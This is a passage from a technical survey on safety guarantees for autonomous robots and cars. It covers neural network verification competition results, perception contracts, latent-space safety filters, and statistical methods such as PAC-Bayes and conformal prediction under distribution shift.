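Each ReLU whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Verifiers therefore compute tighter bounds before they split into cases. Linear bound propagation does this by tracking how each bound depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so the sum is at most 1. This proves that y is at least 0.5 without splitting. Other tools enclose the possible values in geometric shapes, such as zonotopes or star sets, and compute how each layer changes the shape.

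The verifier stops when it has proved the property, found an input that violates it, or run out of time. Many tools start by searching for a violation, changing an input step by step in whichever direction worsens the output most. If this search finds none, the tool still has to prove the property, since the search may have missed one.

### How far the verifiers get

A yearly competition compares these tools on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports that thirteen tools took part. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranks seven tools from the previous round.

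The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, each with a network, an input set, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with splitting and runs on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. A deliberately simple baseline that searches for counterexamples and propagates bounds without splitting solved 1,551.

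The overall score combines very different problems. The table gives the winner's results on five of the benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Input set | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | From one changed pixel to small changes everywhere | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Object classifier for an indoor robot (MetaRoom) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Camera shifts of about 0.01 mm, or turns of about 0.00025° | 93 | 6 | 1 |
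| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Each colour value changes by at most 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Each colour value changes by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Generated road images (cGAN) | 0.5 to 68 million | Small ranges of distance and four scene settings | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its problems are to solve. The winner solved every problem for a network with 138 million parameters but left more than a third undecided for transformers with less than a thousandth as many. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU networks, and the transformer benchmark's designers had removed the problems that simple methods could solve.

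The traffic sign results are the most worrying for a driverless car. These networks store their weights as +1 or −1 to save computation, and two of the three classified over 95% of German test signs correctly. Yet no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. High accuracy on a test set is therefore weak evidence that a network will correctly classify slightly altered copies of the same signs.

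Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One benchmark contains networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten categories. A network trained for changes of up to 2/255 classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it classified 66% correctly under every such change. For a network with the same architecture trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

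### Trusting the verifier

A faulty verifier can report a proof of a false property. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than the overall winner. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark is a poor test of whether a verifier is correct. Its designers had removed the cases where they could find a counterexample, so a program that declared every property true could also have scored 200. On other problems, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

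Rounding also causes difficulty, because many verification methods treat numbers as exact while the computer that runs the network rounds them. On a benchmark named after adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported proofs of 34 of the 50 properties and Vibecheck reported counterexamples to 17, so at least one property must have received both verdicts. The organisers penalised neither tool, probably because a rule accepts a counterexample if the network's output comes within 0.0001 of violating the property, but doesn't count it as evidence against another tool's proof. A car's network would need to separate "brake" from "drive on" by a margin larger than such rounding errors.

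### A known image and a new scene

Most of these image problems concern a small neighbourhood of one known image. MetaRoom comes closest to a moving robot, since its input sets represent camera movements. But each certificate covers a shift of 0.01 mm in either direction, a distance that a car at 20 m/s travels in half a microsecond. Covering the 28.6 m before an obstacle would take about 1.4 million certificates, and these would apply to only one street in one kind of light.

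Enlarging the neighbourhood doesn't solve the problem. A pedestrian who takes one step changes some pixels by far more than 1/255. If the engineer allows every pixel to change that much independently, the set will also contain images in which the pedestrian has faded into the background, and no correct network could satisfy the property on that set. The engineer needs a set limited to images that real changes to the scene could produce.

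The cGAN benchmark uses a generative network that turns five numbers into a road image. One number sets the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the other four control the surroundings. A second network, joined to the first, estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance for every combination of the five numbers within small ranges. The 12 counterexamples are combinations for which the estimate falls outside the permitted range.

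Another benchmark applies the same idea to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. It uses two numbers for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the image. The tools must check that the controller's output stays close to that of a simpler linear model, which engineers can analyse more easily. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, proving this in 59 and finding a counterexample in one.

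These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. Applying them to a real road requires assuming that, for every image the camera might record there, the generator can produce either that image or one that the vision network treats the same way. If the generator was trained on images of dry roads in daylight, for example, the proofs give no assurance about snow at dusk.

Verifiers can cover every state in a region if the network receives the state directly. One benchmark tests whether a learned safety certificate is valid throughout a bounded state space, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Another tests stability properties of a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, and α,β-CROWN proved 68 of them and refuted 12. These properties depend on the dynamics as well as the controller, so they are much closer to the braking proof than a claim about one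 image is. But they assume that the controller is given the drone's position and speed, and the drone benchmark also approximates the dynamics with a small neural network.

### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra and colleagues proposed perception contracts to connect proofs about controllers with the errors of vision networks. A contract states how far the estimated state may be from the true one:

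for every state x and every environment e in the operating domain, estimate(image(x, e)) is in C(x)

Here e covers everything else that affects the image, such as the light, the weather and the colour of a pedestrian's coat. C(x) is the set of estimates that the contract permits when the true state is x. The engineer then proves that the controller keeps the car safe whichever of these estimates it receives. This lets the engineer treat perception error as another disturbance with a known bound, without including pixels in the proof.

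Suppose the contract allows the car's distance estimate to be wrong by 10% in either direction, and its speed measurement is exact. On a road that permits 7 m/s² of braking, the car must start to brake at a true distance of at least 28.6 m. The estimate could be 31.4 m at that point, so the car must brake when the estimate falls to 31.4 m. If the estimate is 10% too low, the car will brake at a true distance of 34.9 m, about 6 m earlier than necessary. With a permitted error of 50%, it might brake as early as 86 m from the obstacle.

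A Level III proof can show that the car is safe if the contract holds. Establishing the contract is harder, because it is a factual claim about every image the car will receive in its operating domain. Network verification can establish it for images close to known ones, or for every image a generator produces. For real streets, engineers usually have to record images at known distances and measure the errors.

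Future errors can exceed the largest error in a sample. With enough samples, engineers can state a bound that holds with some probability, provided that future images come from the same distribution. The overall guarantee is then Level II. One robotaxi tracked only the front half of an articulated bus. A sample without such buses would not have revealed this fault, and the error would have broken almost any useful contract.

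A contract at least gives engineers a quantity to measure. They can compare the estimate with a LiDAR reading, for example, and find the conditions in which the error is too large. They can then improve the network, exclude those conditions from the operating domain or accept a wider C(x), without redoing the analysis of the brakes.

Engineers already divide the work in a similar way. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow pipes and cables. Its developers verified the networks that label the sonar images and some aspects of the control loop. They also used simulation, and reachability calculations during operation, because ocean currents and other disturbances are only partly predictable.

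### A safe set learned from images

A perception contract still needs a state that someone can define. For a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, the state would have to include the shape of the bag and the position of every sweet, and a model would have to predict how they all move. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) instead uses a latent safety filter, which computes the safe set in a representation learned from images.

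An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The encoder and the transition model together form a world model, which learns from recordings of images and actions.

A failure classifier ℓ(z) replaces the hand-written margin to failure. People label recorded images as safe or failed, which is much easier than writing an equation for a failure such as spilled sweets. Training then pushes the classifier's score above a chosen positive number δ for safe images and below −δ for failed ones.

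The last step is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability in the latent space. Reinforcement learning approximates the value function from the discounted safety Bellman equation, with ℓ(z) as the margin and the world model predicting the next state. Training takes place inside the world model, so this step requires no more real spills. When the robot is running, the filter predicts the latent state each proposed action would lead to. If the value there is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the filter substitutes its own policy's estimate of the safest action.

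This version protects less than the original game because it averages over the predicted outcomes instead of assuming the worst disturbance. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of leading to a value of 1 and a 50% chance of leading to −0.8. The average is +0.1, so the filter could treat the action as safe even though it leads to an unsafe state half the time. Nakamura and colleagues note that the method could instead use a risk measure or the worst of several samples.

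### The car, the blocks and the sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a problem with a known answer. A simulated car drives at a constant 1 m/s and has to steer around an obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The filter receives the car's heading and a 128 × 128 pixel image, which the encoder turns into 544 numbers. The training data consisted of 2,000 drives with random steering.

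Compared with a grid solution, the latent filter wrongly accepted 0.3% of all states as safe and wrongly rejected 2.1%. A filter that learned from the exact position instead of images wrongly accepted 1.1% and rejected 0.8%. Working from images therefore reduced accuracy very little here, although the latent filter accepted 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe.

They then started the car in 250 states from which the exact controller always avoids the obstacle. The latent filter's policy succeeded from 240 of them, and the policy that knew the exact position from 246. A true robust safe set would have allowed no failures from these states.

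In the second simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a green block standing between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, a rule that a ban on contact can't express. In one recorded failure, the value function became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect the fallen blocks until step 28.

In 50 trials without a filter, the arm knocked over a red block 36% of the time. The latent filter reduced this to 20%, and the arm picked up the green block safely in all the other trials. With a safety critic, which estimates the probability of a violation, the arm knocked over the red block 28% of the time at one threshold. A stricter threshold lowered this to 22%, but the arm then failed to finish the task in 70% of trials.

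The hardware test used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 attempts: 1,000 with random actions, 150 that lifted the bag without a spill, and 150 that spilled sweets. They also trained a policy that was likely to fail, using examples of people lifting the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside.

Once the seal was gone, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of the four spills with the filter involved a single sweet, and the other lost 24% of the bag. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But four failures in 15 runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 8% to 55%.

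The filter also didn't increase spills with a better policy, trained on careful lifts, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter. When a person controlled the arm, the filter blocked a sharp pull on the closed end of the bag but only slowed a sideways movement.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter in unfamiliar conditions by replaying a movement known to cause spills. The filter prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table, but not with bags of ordinary and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. With the ordinary M&Ms, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. They suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, but that the transition model had no data on how stiffer bags behave.

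All of this evidence is empirical. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation lacks formal assurances because its world model, classifier and value function can each be wrong. Even an exact solution of the equation would guarantee safety only with respect to the learned world model and classifier.

### Predicted escapes that don't exist

A world model trained on too little data can make a dangerous action look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car that has to avoid two regions. The training data contained no drives into one of them. When the world model predicted such a drive, it produced images in which the car jumped from the edge of the region to a safe place.

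Reachability makes this kind of error worse. The value function rates each state by its best available action, so wrongly predicting that a single action avoids failure is enough to make a state count as safe when failure is unavoidable. A policy trained on those values may then choose that action in an emergency.

Gaps in the data can also make a filter too cautious. In another test, Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's world model only on driving straight and turning left. The resulting filter rejected states from which the car could escape only by turning right. An engineer therefore can't assume that errors caused by missing data will be harmless.

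Checking whether a predicted state looks familiar doesn't catch the jump, because the safe place where the car ends up looks perfectly normal. Seo and colleagues instead check whether the model has a sound basis for predicting the transition from a given state and action. Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to make the same prediction and measures how much they disagree:

u = H(all predictions combined) − average of H(each prediction)

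The entropy H measures how spread out a prediction is. If every network predicts that a block is equally likely to fall left or right, the networks agree that the outcome is random. The combined prediction is then no more spread out than each separate one, so u is zero. If half of the networks confidently predict left and the other half confidently predict right, the combined prediction is much more spread out than the separate ones. In that case u is large, which indicates that the training data did not determine which prediction is right.

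UNISafe then treats a transition with too much disagreement as a failure. The margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is the largest disagreement allowed and κ is a positive scaling factor. Because this margin goes into the reachability calculation, the filter also avoids states from which every option leads to a failure or a prediction it can't rely on.

In a simple test, Seo and colleagues removed every example of failure from the car's training data. UNISafe still identified 95% of the unsafe states and accepted 93% of the safe ones. A detector that used only predicted states identified 56% of the unsafe ones. When the threshold ε was raised by 0.3, UNISafe identified 43% of the unsafe states instead of 95%.

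### The cost of caution

In the harder test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without making the top one fall off. Seo and colleagues ran each method from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without an uncertainty check | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
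| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe counting randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding the uncertainty check cut failures by a third, far more than chance would explain over 1,000 runs. It also raised the share of overridden actions from 7% to 38%. The version in the last row failed slightly less often than UNISafe, but the difference could be due to chance. That version left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished because it also avoided actions whose outcomes were random but well understood.

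Seo and colleagues also trained a version of the filter on successful attempts alone, so that every failure counted as unfamiliar. This version failed in 28% of runs, only slightly less often than the ordinary latent filter, so examples of failure are still useful even when the filter can recognise unfamiliar transitions.

A test on a real robot arm playing Jenga replayed 50 recorded movements that had made the tower collapse. UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the filter without an uncertainty check. The training data included 90 failures. Such data is harder to collect with cars and pedestrians than with wooden blocks.

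UNISafe's statistical guarantee covers only the uncertainty check. Seo and colleagues set the check's threshold, ε, by applying conformal prediction to held-out data. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the training data, then with a chosen probability, at least a chosen share of its transitions will have uncertainty below ε. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not how many unfamiliar transitions the check will miss, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar transitions.

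The networks can also all make the same wrong prediction, since they are trained on the same recordings and a bias in the data may affect them in the same way. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the model can be inaccurate even in familiar situations, and that the method assumes the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and encounters no unknown disturbances.

Calibration can also help define failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify a failure by giving the robot an image of it. The filter compares its latent state with the encoded image and counts anything similar enough as a failure. The user can therefore change the rule without retraining, for example if a robot sweeping a table has to keep objects out of an area one day and collect them there the next.

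Agrawal and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the similarity threshold from pairs of states that people have labelled as similar or different. This guarantees that the failure set includes at least a chosen share of the states similar to the user's image, as long as new pairs resemble the calibration data. However, the filter applies this threshold to a learned value function, which predicts whether the robot will reach such a state later. They assume that this function's errors are small, because calibrating it directly would require knowing which states are truly unsafe.

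## Statistical guarantees for new environments

A guarantee can cover environments an agent has never encountered if they come from the same probability distribution as a sample of environments in which engineers have measured its behaviour. The engineers do not need a disturbance set or a formula for what a camera might see, but they must accept a stated failure rate, so these guarantees belong to Safety Level II.

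*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) derives guarantees for how robots that learn will perform in new environments. An environment E is everything outside the robot that affects a run, such as the positions of obstacles, a gust of wind or the object a gripper has to pick up. The engineer has N environments drawn independently from an unknown distribution D, and can run or simulate a policy in each. Every run has a cost between 0 and 1. If the cost is 1 for a run with a collision and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a collision.

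The statistics of test mileage are enough for a policy that was not adjusted to the sample environments. Learning invalidates them because it picks whichever policy did best on those same environments. Suppose 1,000 policies each collide in half of all environments. If their results are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets through ten sample environments without a collision, and training would choose such a policy.

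### Paying for the fit

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") adds a penalty for this selection. Before seeing the sample, the engineer fixes a prior P₀, which spreads probability over the possible policies. Training then uses the sample to choose another distribution P, the posterior, and the robot draws its policy from P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

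C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

C_D(P) is the expected cost in new environments, and C_S(P) is the average cost in the N sampled ones. KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far training moved the posterior from the prior. If the prior gives 50 policies equal weight and training settles on one, the divergence is ln 50, or 3.9. A poor prior makes the bound looser, but the bound remains valid.

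For a divergence of 5, 1,000 sampled environments and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the logarithm is 8.75, the sum is 13.75, and the square root of 13.75/2,000 is 0.083. A policy that collided in 5% of the sampled environments will therefore collide in at most 13.3% of new ones. Majumdar and colleagues report their results with a tighter form of the bound, which gives 9.5% in this case.

The tighter form still needs a lot of data to certify that failures are rare. A bound of one in a million requires about 13.5 million environments, even with no collisions in the sample and zero divergence.

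### Cylinders, mugs and a small drone

In Majumdar and colleagues' first test, a simulated ground robot drove at 2.5 m/s among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders, steering with a 20-ray depth sensor. They used training to choose a distribution over 50 simple steering rules, then estimated its true success rate from 100,000 further environments.

| Training environments | Guaranteed success | Estimated true success |
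|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

With 10,000 environments, the guaranteed success rate is close to the true rate. More data would hardly raise the guarantee, because these steering rules lead to collisions about 8% of the time.

The second test used a neural network that turns a depth image into a grasp for a robot arm. After training on 2,000 simulated objects, the policy had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% and picked up 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the penalty picked up about 78%, so the penalty also seems to have reduced overfitting.

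A real drone with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. This result is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 68% to 99%. The guarantee also came from 1,000 simulated environments, so applying it to the drone assumes that the simulator behaves like the drone and generates obstacle courses like the real ones. The drone had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system supplied simulated readings.

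Later work has looked for better priors, since a prior that already favours good policies reduces the divergence and so tightens the bound. Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, build the prior from synthetic environments, for example using hollow cylinders in place of mugs. They train one policy on each of many synthetic datasets, give these policies equal weight, and then use the scarce real environments only to adjust the weights. The bound holds even if the synthetic environments are inaccurate, because any prior is allowed. On two simulated tasks, flying a drone by camera and grasping mugs, they obtained guaranteed success in 80 to 95% of new environments, so even the best guarantee allows failure in one environment out of twenty.

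The assumption of independent samples is a persistent difficulty. In *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) call its violation a "particularly critical issue" for robots, because each movement determines what the robot can see next. A thousand camera frames from one street are closer to one environment than to a thousand, so an engineer who sets N to 1,000 gets a bound that is far too optimistic. Their review covers ergodic control, which plans a robot's motion so that the time it spends in each region matches a chosen distribution. This makes the data more nearly independent, but it can't provide data from streets the robot never visited.

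### Calibrating a margin of error

Conformal prediction starts from a model that someone has already trained and measures how wrong it tends to be. The engineer picks a score, a number that is larger when the model did worse in an episode, and records it in K calibration episodes that played no part in training. To allow a failure rate of α, the engineer sorts the scores and sets the threshold q to the k-th smallest, where

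k = (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The score in a new episode is then at most q with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof assumes only that the episodes are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the K + 1 ranks among all the scores, so it is among the k lowest with probability at least k/(K + 1). The model can be any neural network, and its errors can follow any distribution.

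For the braking car, the score could be the vision network's largest overestimate of the distance during one approach to an obstacle. With 99 recorded approaches and α = 5%, q is the 95th smallest of these scores. If q is 3 m, the car should brake when its estimate falls to 31.6 m. With probability at least 95%, the true distance is then at least the 28.6 m that the car needs to stop on a dry road.

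The rank k can't exceed K. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) sets the threshold to infinity when k would be larger than K, which happens when α is below 1/(K + 1). With 99 approaches, the lowest failure rate that can be certified is therefore 1%. Certifying a rate of one in a million requires 999,999 calibration episodes, and the threshold is then the largest error among them.

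The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low. Binny and Dixit therefore use a version of the guarantee that holds, at a chosen confidence, for the particular set an engineer has. At 99% confidence, the 95% becomes about 89% with 99 approaches and about 93% with 999.

The coverage, like an expected-cost limit, is an average over scenarios. If 4% of approaches happen at dusk, the car can meet its 95% coverage even if the network is wrong by more than 3 m in all of them. The engineer can calibrate separately for dusk, but must first think of dusk as a separate case and record enough approaches in that light.

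### Planning around people

A motion planner must predict where other road users will go. Lindemann and colleagues published a planner in 2023 that calibrates these predictions, and much of the later work builds on it. In the simplest version, the score is the largest distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions at any time in an episode. The planner then keeps the car at least b + q from every predicted position, where b is the required separation. If the pedestrian is never more than q from the predicted position, the car stays at least b from the pedestrian.

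Because the score is a maximum over the whole episode, the guarantee covers all its steps together, not just each one separately. A planner that replans continually needs a margin for each combination of when a prediction is made and what time it is for. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) divide each error by a typical error for its combination before taking the maximum, so a prediction one second ahead gets a smaller margin than one five seconds ahead.

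Their safety theorem also requires the planner to find an acceptable plan at every step. On a crowded pavement, wide margins may leave no free path, and the theorem then does not apply.

### Designing for every sampled scenario

Scenario optimisation chooses a design that works in all N sampled scenarios and then bounds the probability that it fails in a new one. Campi and Garatti proved the standard result in 2008 for convex problems, in which any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. If the design has d adjustable numbers, the probability that its failure rate exceeds α is at most

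Σ C(N, i) αⁱ (1 − α)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios from N. To keep this below β, it is enough to have

N ≥ (2/α)(ln(1/β) + d)

Suppose an engineer sets a car's braking distance from 20 m/s by sampling N roads and picking the shortest distance that would have stopped the car on all of them. This design has one adjustable number, so d = 1 and the sum reduces to (1 − α)^N. Sampling 270 roads is then enough to certify a failure rate of at most 5%, with a one-in-a-million chance that the true rate is higher. By the simple rule, a design with ten adjustable numbers needs at most 953 roads for the same guarantee.

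Conformal prediction gives the same distance from those 270 roads when set to its lowest possible failure rate, which is 1/271, or 0.4%. Both figures are right because the 0.4% is an average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn, while the 5% holds for all but one sample in a million.

A learned safe set usually has a threshold on the network's value, a single adjustable number however large the network is. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray certified their neural reachability sets with a sampling test of this family. If m of N simulated starting states fail, and the sum above, with i running from 0 to m, is at most β, then at most a share α of the set is unsafe, with confidence 1 − β. With 5,000 starting states, α = 5% and β = one in a million, the test allows just under 180 failures. An engineer who tries several thresholds has to test each on new states and divide β among the attempts.

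### What a shift in conditions does

All three methods assume that the new environment comes from the same distribution as the sample. If it comes from a different one, the total variation distance ε measures the difference between the two distributions as the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same event. One such event is that the score is at most q, so 95% coverage can fall to 95% − ε but no lower.

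Actual coverage can fall close to the guaranteed minimum. Suppose 1% of the calibration approaches were on ice, and the car's margin was too small in all of those and in enough others to make 5% in total. In winter, 11% of approaches are on ice and nothing else changes. Then ε is 10%, the guaranteed coverage is 85%, and the actual coverage is 85.4%.

A small shift can greatly weaken a strong guarantee. With ε = 1%, a failure rate of one in a million can rise to just over one in a hundred.

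If the engineer knows ε, they can compensate by calibrating for higher coverage. To keep 95% coverage when ε = 3%, the car needs a threshold calibrated for 98%. But once ε reaches 5%, no finite threshold can guarantee 95% coverage, because the shifted episodes could all have arbitrarily large errors.

Majumdar and colleagues extend PAC-Bayes in a similar way, by limiting how far the new distribution can diverge from the old one. They trained the ground robot among cylinders and tested it among cylinders that were 0.11 m larger in radius on average, a divergence of 0.082. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3% for any new distribution within that limit, compared with 93.0% for a policy trained and used without a shift. The actual success rates were about 92% with the shift and 95% without it. The guarantee dropped more than the actual rate because it covers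 the worst shift of that size, and making the cylinders larger was a milder shift.

#### Synthetic calibration data

Rahaman and colleagues avoid much of this loss by calibrating for the conditions that the car observes. They assume that a measurable quantity, such as traffic density, captures how conditions vary. A generative model learns how the prediction errors depend on this quantity. During driving, the planner measures it, generates synthetic errors to match and calibrates on those. A robust margin then only has to cover the difference between the synthetic errors and the real ones:

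q_robust = q + Δ(r)

where r bounds the remaining shift and Δ(r) is the extra margin. For one choice of distance, under which no score moves by more than r, the extra margin is simply r.

The test used a simulated two-lane corridor with one controlled vehicle, two moving obstacles and ten increasingly shifted environments. The observed quantity was the obstacles' sideways speed, and the target coverage was 90%. Calibration on the original environment alone led to frequent safety violations when the vehicle planned once and then followed its plan. Synthetic data without the extra margin also led to violations. Two versions with the margin maintained the target coverage and almost perfect safety in all ten environments.

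Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even where coverage fell, so part of the safety came from feedback rather than calibration. The generative model had trained on five of the ten environments, and four of the other five lay between those, so the test mostly measured interpolation. Speed is also an obstacle, because planning took 42 milliseconds per step on its own but up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples, while the simulation advanced in steps of an eighth of a second.

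#### Correcting the margin on the move

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no estimate of the shift. It changes the margin according to recent errors. One simple rule is

next q = q + s(miss − α)

where s is a step size, and miss is 1 if the last error exceeded q and 0 otherwise. With α = 5% and s = 1 m, each miss widens the margin by 0.95 m and each success narrows it by 0.05 m, so the two balance at one miss in twenty. As long as the errors stay bounded, the share of misses approaches 5% over a long run, whatever the sequence of conditions.

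Adaptive methods guarantee an average miss rate over the long run. Misses may still cluster in the first minutes of a snowstorm, because these methods widen their margins only after a miss. Several recent planners use them, and Rahaman and colleagues object that the resulting guarantees don't ensure safety at each point in time.

### Shift that the agent causes

An agent's own behavior can also cause the distribution shift. For example, an engineer might record how pedestrians move around a car with no safety margin, use the recordings to calibrate a margin, and install it. The car then gives pedestrians more room, so they walk differently, and the recordings no longer describe their behavior.

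Binny and Dixit repeat the calibration until the margin stabilises. In each round, they run the planner with its current margin, record how everyone moves, recalibrate, and move the margin most of the way to the new value. They prove that this converges if changing the margin alters behaviour only a little and the altered behaviour changes the margin only a little, so that each round's change is smaller than the last. The safety guarantee applies to the final margin.

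In the simulations, agents had to cross an area without colliding. A safe arrival means reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision, and a miss is a position outside the predicted region. The permitted miss rate was 15% with two agents and 10% with three.

| Agents | Method | Collisions | Misses | Safe arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No margin | 43% | – | 57% |
| 2 | Calibrated once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
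| 2 | Calibrated repeatedly | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Calibrated and retrained repeatedly | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97% |
| 3 | No margin | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| 3 | Calibrated once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Calibrated repeatedly | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Calibrated and retrained repeatedly | 0% | 7.1% | 97% |

Calibrating once made the margin much too wide with two agents, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three agents, all of which used margins, the margin failed four times as often as permitted. An engineer therefore can't assume that a shift the agent itself causes will make it too cautious. Repeated calibration without retraining also slightly exceeded the permitted failure rate with three agents. Binny and Dixit report that its margins, which had seemed to settle, began to change again when they ran more rounds.

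Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments*, want a guarantee in every round, including those before the margin settles. They assume a known limit on how strongly people react: if the car changes its plan by some amount, a pedestrian's path moves by at most β times that amount. The next margin must then be at least

r_next = q + β × (change in the plan)

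where q comes from calibration under the current plan. This is circular, because the new plan depends on the new margin. If the plan changes by at most L per metre of margin, the product κ = βL limits the whole feedback loop, and when q is below the current margin r the solution is

r_next = (q + κr)/(1 + κ)

Suppose the car starts with a margin of 2 m, calibration shows that 1 m would have been enough, and κ is 0.5. The car may reduce the margin only to 1.33 m, because this reduction of 0.67 m could move pedestrians by up to 0.33 m, which must be added to the 1 m. If calibration gives 1 m again, the next margin is 1.11 m.

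A simulation tested the method on a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, with a predictor that ignores this reaction and a coverage target of 90%. The margin shrank to about 0.78 m while coverage stayed at the target. Recalibrating in each round without the allowance for people's reactions made coverage drop to nearly zero in the early rounds. Coverage also fell to nearly zero with a margin of about 0.54 m calibrated once.

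In a second simulation, one drone flew among five others. Its margin shrank from 8 m to about 1 m, but this is weaker evidence for the method because none of the alternatives had a collision either. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions and barely reacted to the change in plan. The test also used κ = 0.6, which meets the safety guarantee's requirement that κ be below 1 but is too high for the proof that the margin converges, which requires κ below 1/3.

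Each round also has a 5% chance of drawing misleading calibration data. Over 20 rounds these chances can add up to 100%, so a fleet that updates its policy often would need a much smaller chance per round, which requires more data.

### Who supplies ε

Each of these methods requires a bound on the size of the shift. Majumdar and colleagues could calculate it because they had created both distributions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive it from a limit on how strongly people react, and also assume a safe initial margin. Rahaman and colleagues write that the size of the shift cannot be known without prior knowledge. They suggest treating it as a tunable parameter, estimating it from a few recordings made in the new conditions, or using recordings from the most similar known conditions.

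The choice of distance determines which surprises a guarantee can cover. Suppose one episode in 100 is now of a kind that never occurred before, and nothing else has changed.

| Distance | What it measures | Value in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Largest change in the probability of any event | 0.01 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence of new from old | Average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability | Infinite |
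| Largest movement of a score | How far the worst-affected score has moved | Depends on how bad the new kind is |

A limit on the divergence therefore rules out every scenario that was impossible under the old distribution, however rare it is under the new one. It allows larger cylinders only if the training distribution could already have produced some of that size. A limit on how far scores move allows new kinds of scenario, but only if the model handles them nearly as well as the old ones. A limit of ε on total variation allows anything in a share ε of episodes, which makes it the natural choice for unknown scenarios. Of the three limits, it is also the one that leaves no finite margin when ε reaches the permitted failure rate.

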